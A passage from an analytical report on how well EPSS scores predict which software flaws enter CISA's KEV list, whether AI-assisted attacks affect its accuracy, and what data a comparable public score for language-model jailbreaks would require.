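Koscinski and colleagues found that 19.9% of the flaws in KEV had reached an EPSS score of 0.5 before they were listed, and conclude that EPSS may not be a reliable predictor by itself. But 22.4% of the flaws had no EPSS score before they entered KEV. Among those that had one, about 26% reached 0.5. The researchers checked scores only at the start of each month, so they could have missed a rise in the last few weeks before a listing.

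A stronger objection is that 0.5 is a very high threshold for a rare event. Suppose 10,000 flaws each have a 5% chance of exploitation, and a perfectly calibrated model gives each one a score of 0.05. Attackers will exploit about 500 of them, and a threshold of 0.5 would count every one of those as a miss.

For example, one flaw that Martinuz and Ceravolo followed had an EPSS score of only 0.035 a week after its publication in December 2025, which still put it in the top 5%. By day 30 the score had risen to 0.638, and the flaw entered KEV in March 2026.

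Low scores can also matter over longer periods. Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues (2026), in *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge*, convert a 30-day probability p to a yearly one by assuming that it stays constant:

yearly probability = 1 − (1 − p)^(365/30)

A score of 0.01 then becomes about an 11.5% chance of exploitation over a year. FIRST has never recommended a threshold, because organisations differ in how much risk they accept and how many flaws they can fix. In its October 2023 example, a threshold of 0.5 caught only about 45% of the exploited flaws, with a precision of about 85%.

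This answers the criticism of the 0.5 result but does not explain all the misses. SCADA StrangeLove (2025), a security blog, points out that even a threshold of 0.1 misses about half of the flaws in KEV. Martinuz and Ceravolo used no fixed threshold, and EPSS still missed most of the flaws that later entered KEV.

Cyentia's *Why does EPSS score some CVEs on the KEV so low?* partly explains these low scores. Low-scoring flaws in KEV are more likely to require access to the machine itself or existing privileges, or to have no public exploit code. EPSS can learn only from attacks that its partners' sensors detect, and the attacks that lead to a KEV listing may be of a different kind. EPSS still often misses those attacks, which matters to a company worried about them.

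### Has AI made the scores less accurate?

AI could make EPSS less accurate if it helps attackers exploit flaws before any public evidence appears, or attack kinds of flaws they used to ignore. In April 2026 Anthropic nevertheless advised security teams preparing for AI-assisted attacks to patch everything in KEV first, then use EPSS to prioritise the rest, as O'Reilly's *Predict, Don't Enumerate* recounts. Some security leaders objected that EPSS relies on lagging data, according to daily.dev's *Anthropic bets on EPSS for the coming bug surge*.

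Speed is a weakness of the score, whether or not AI is responsible. In the 2025 group, 92 flaws had entered KEV by day 30, so a score read that day came too late for them. Another 40 entered in the next 180 days. CrowdSec's *How to prioritise CVEs by real exploitation, beyond CVSS, EPSS and KEV* (2026) says the most dangerous exploitation happens in the first hours and days after a flaw's release. It adds that a CISA directive now gives US agencies 72 hours to fix the highest-risk exploited flaws on publicly exposed systems.

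Nucleus' *EPSS Score Is Predictive, but Late* examined 22 of the 122 flaws that entered KEV between October 2025 and March 2026. The median change in EPSS score was 121 times larger after listing than before. This suggests that the score often rises only after the danger is public. However, the listing itself may have caused some of the later rise, the sample is small, and Nucleus sells vulnerability management software.

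AI also helps researchers find flaws, and so far it seems to have helped them more than attackers. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports this from an analysis by the security firm VulnCheck. The share exploited will probably rise above 1%, since attackers have had little time to use the newest flaws. If AI finds many flaws that nobody exploits, the base rate of exploitation will fall, and the precision of a fixed EPSS threshold could fall too, even if EPSS ranks flaws as well as before.

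This evidence does not show that AI-assisted exploitation has made EPSS less accurate in 2026. The strongest direct evidence is the group of 11 flaws, which is too small to reveal a moderate decline and was scored entirely by version 4. Version 5 cannot be tested by the same method until mid-December 2026, when the first flaws it scored at day 30 will complete the 180-day follow-up.

### What a jailbreak score would need

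EPSS depends on a shared list of flaws. Each published flaw has an official identifier, so FIRST can match one company's attack records with another's exploit code and the NVD's description. Jailbreaks have no comparable public list, though the bug bounty firm 0DIN keeps its own collection. To build one, researchers would have to decide when a new wording counts as a new jailbreak, because attackers can keep rewording the same one.

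Such a score also needs records of real attacks from many organisations. For jailbreaks, model providers hold most of these records and publish only selected cases. EPSS shows that companies can contribute to a public score without releasing their data. However, outsiders cannot fully check the EPSS model because FIRST does not share its data or code, partly at the request of commercial partners.

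Finally, someone has to retrain the model as attackers change their methods. FIRST once expected to do this at least twice a year, but the daily files that Martinuz and Ceravolo used, from March 2025 to April 2026, all came from one version. A jailbreak score would probably need retraining more often, because the hidden states it is computed from change whenever a developer retrains the language model, while a published software flaw stays the same until someone patches it.

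The internal score most similar to EPSS is the classifier that Luo and colleagues trained on attack outcomes. Those outcomes came from a benchmark, whereas EPSS is trained on observed exploitation by attackers.

Even with all this data, EPSS predicts only which flaws will attract attacks, not whether an attack on a particular company will succeed. Its makers acknowledge in Empirical Security's *Anthropic Is Right About EPSS. That Still Leaves the Hard Part* that it has no information about which software a company runs, what attackers can reach, or which other defences are in place.
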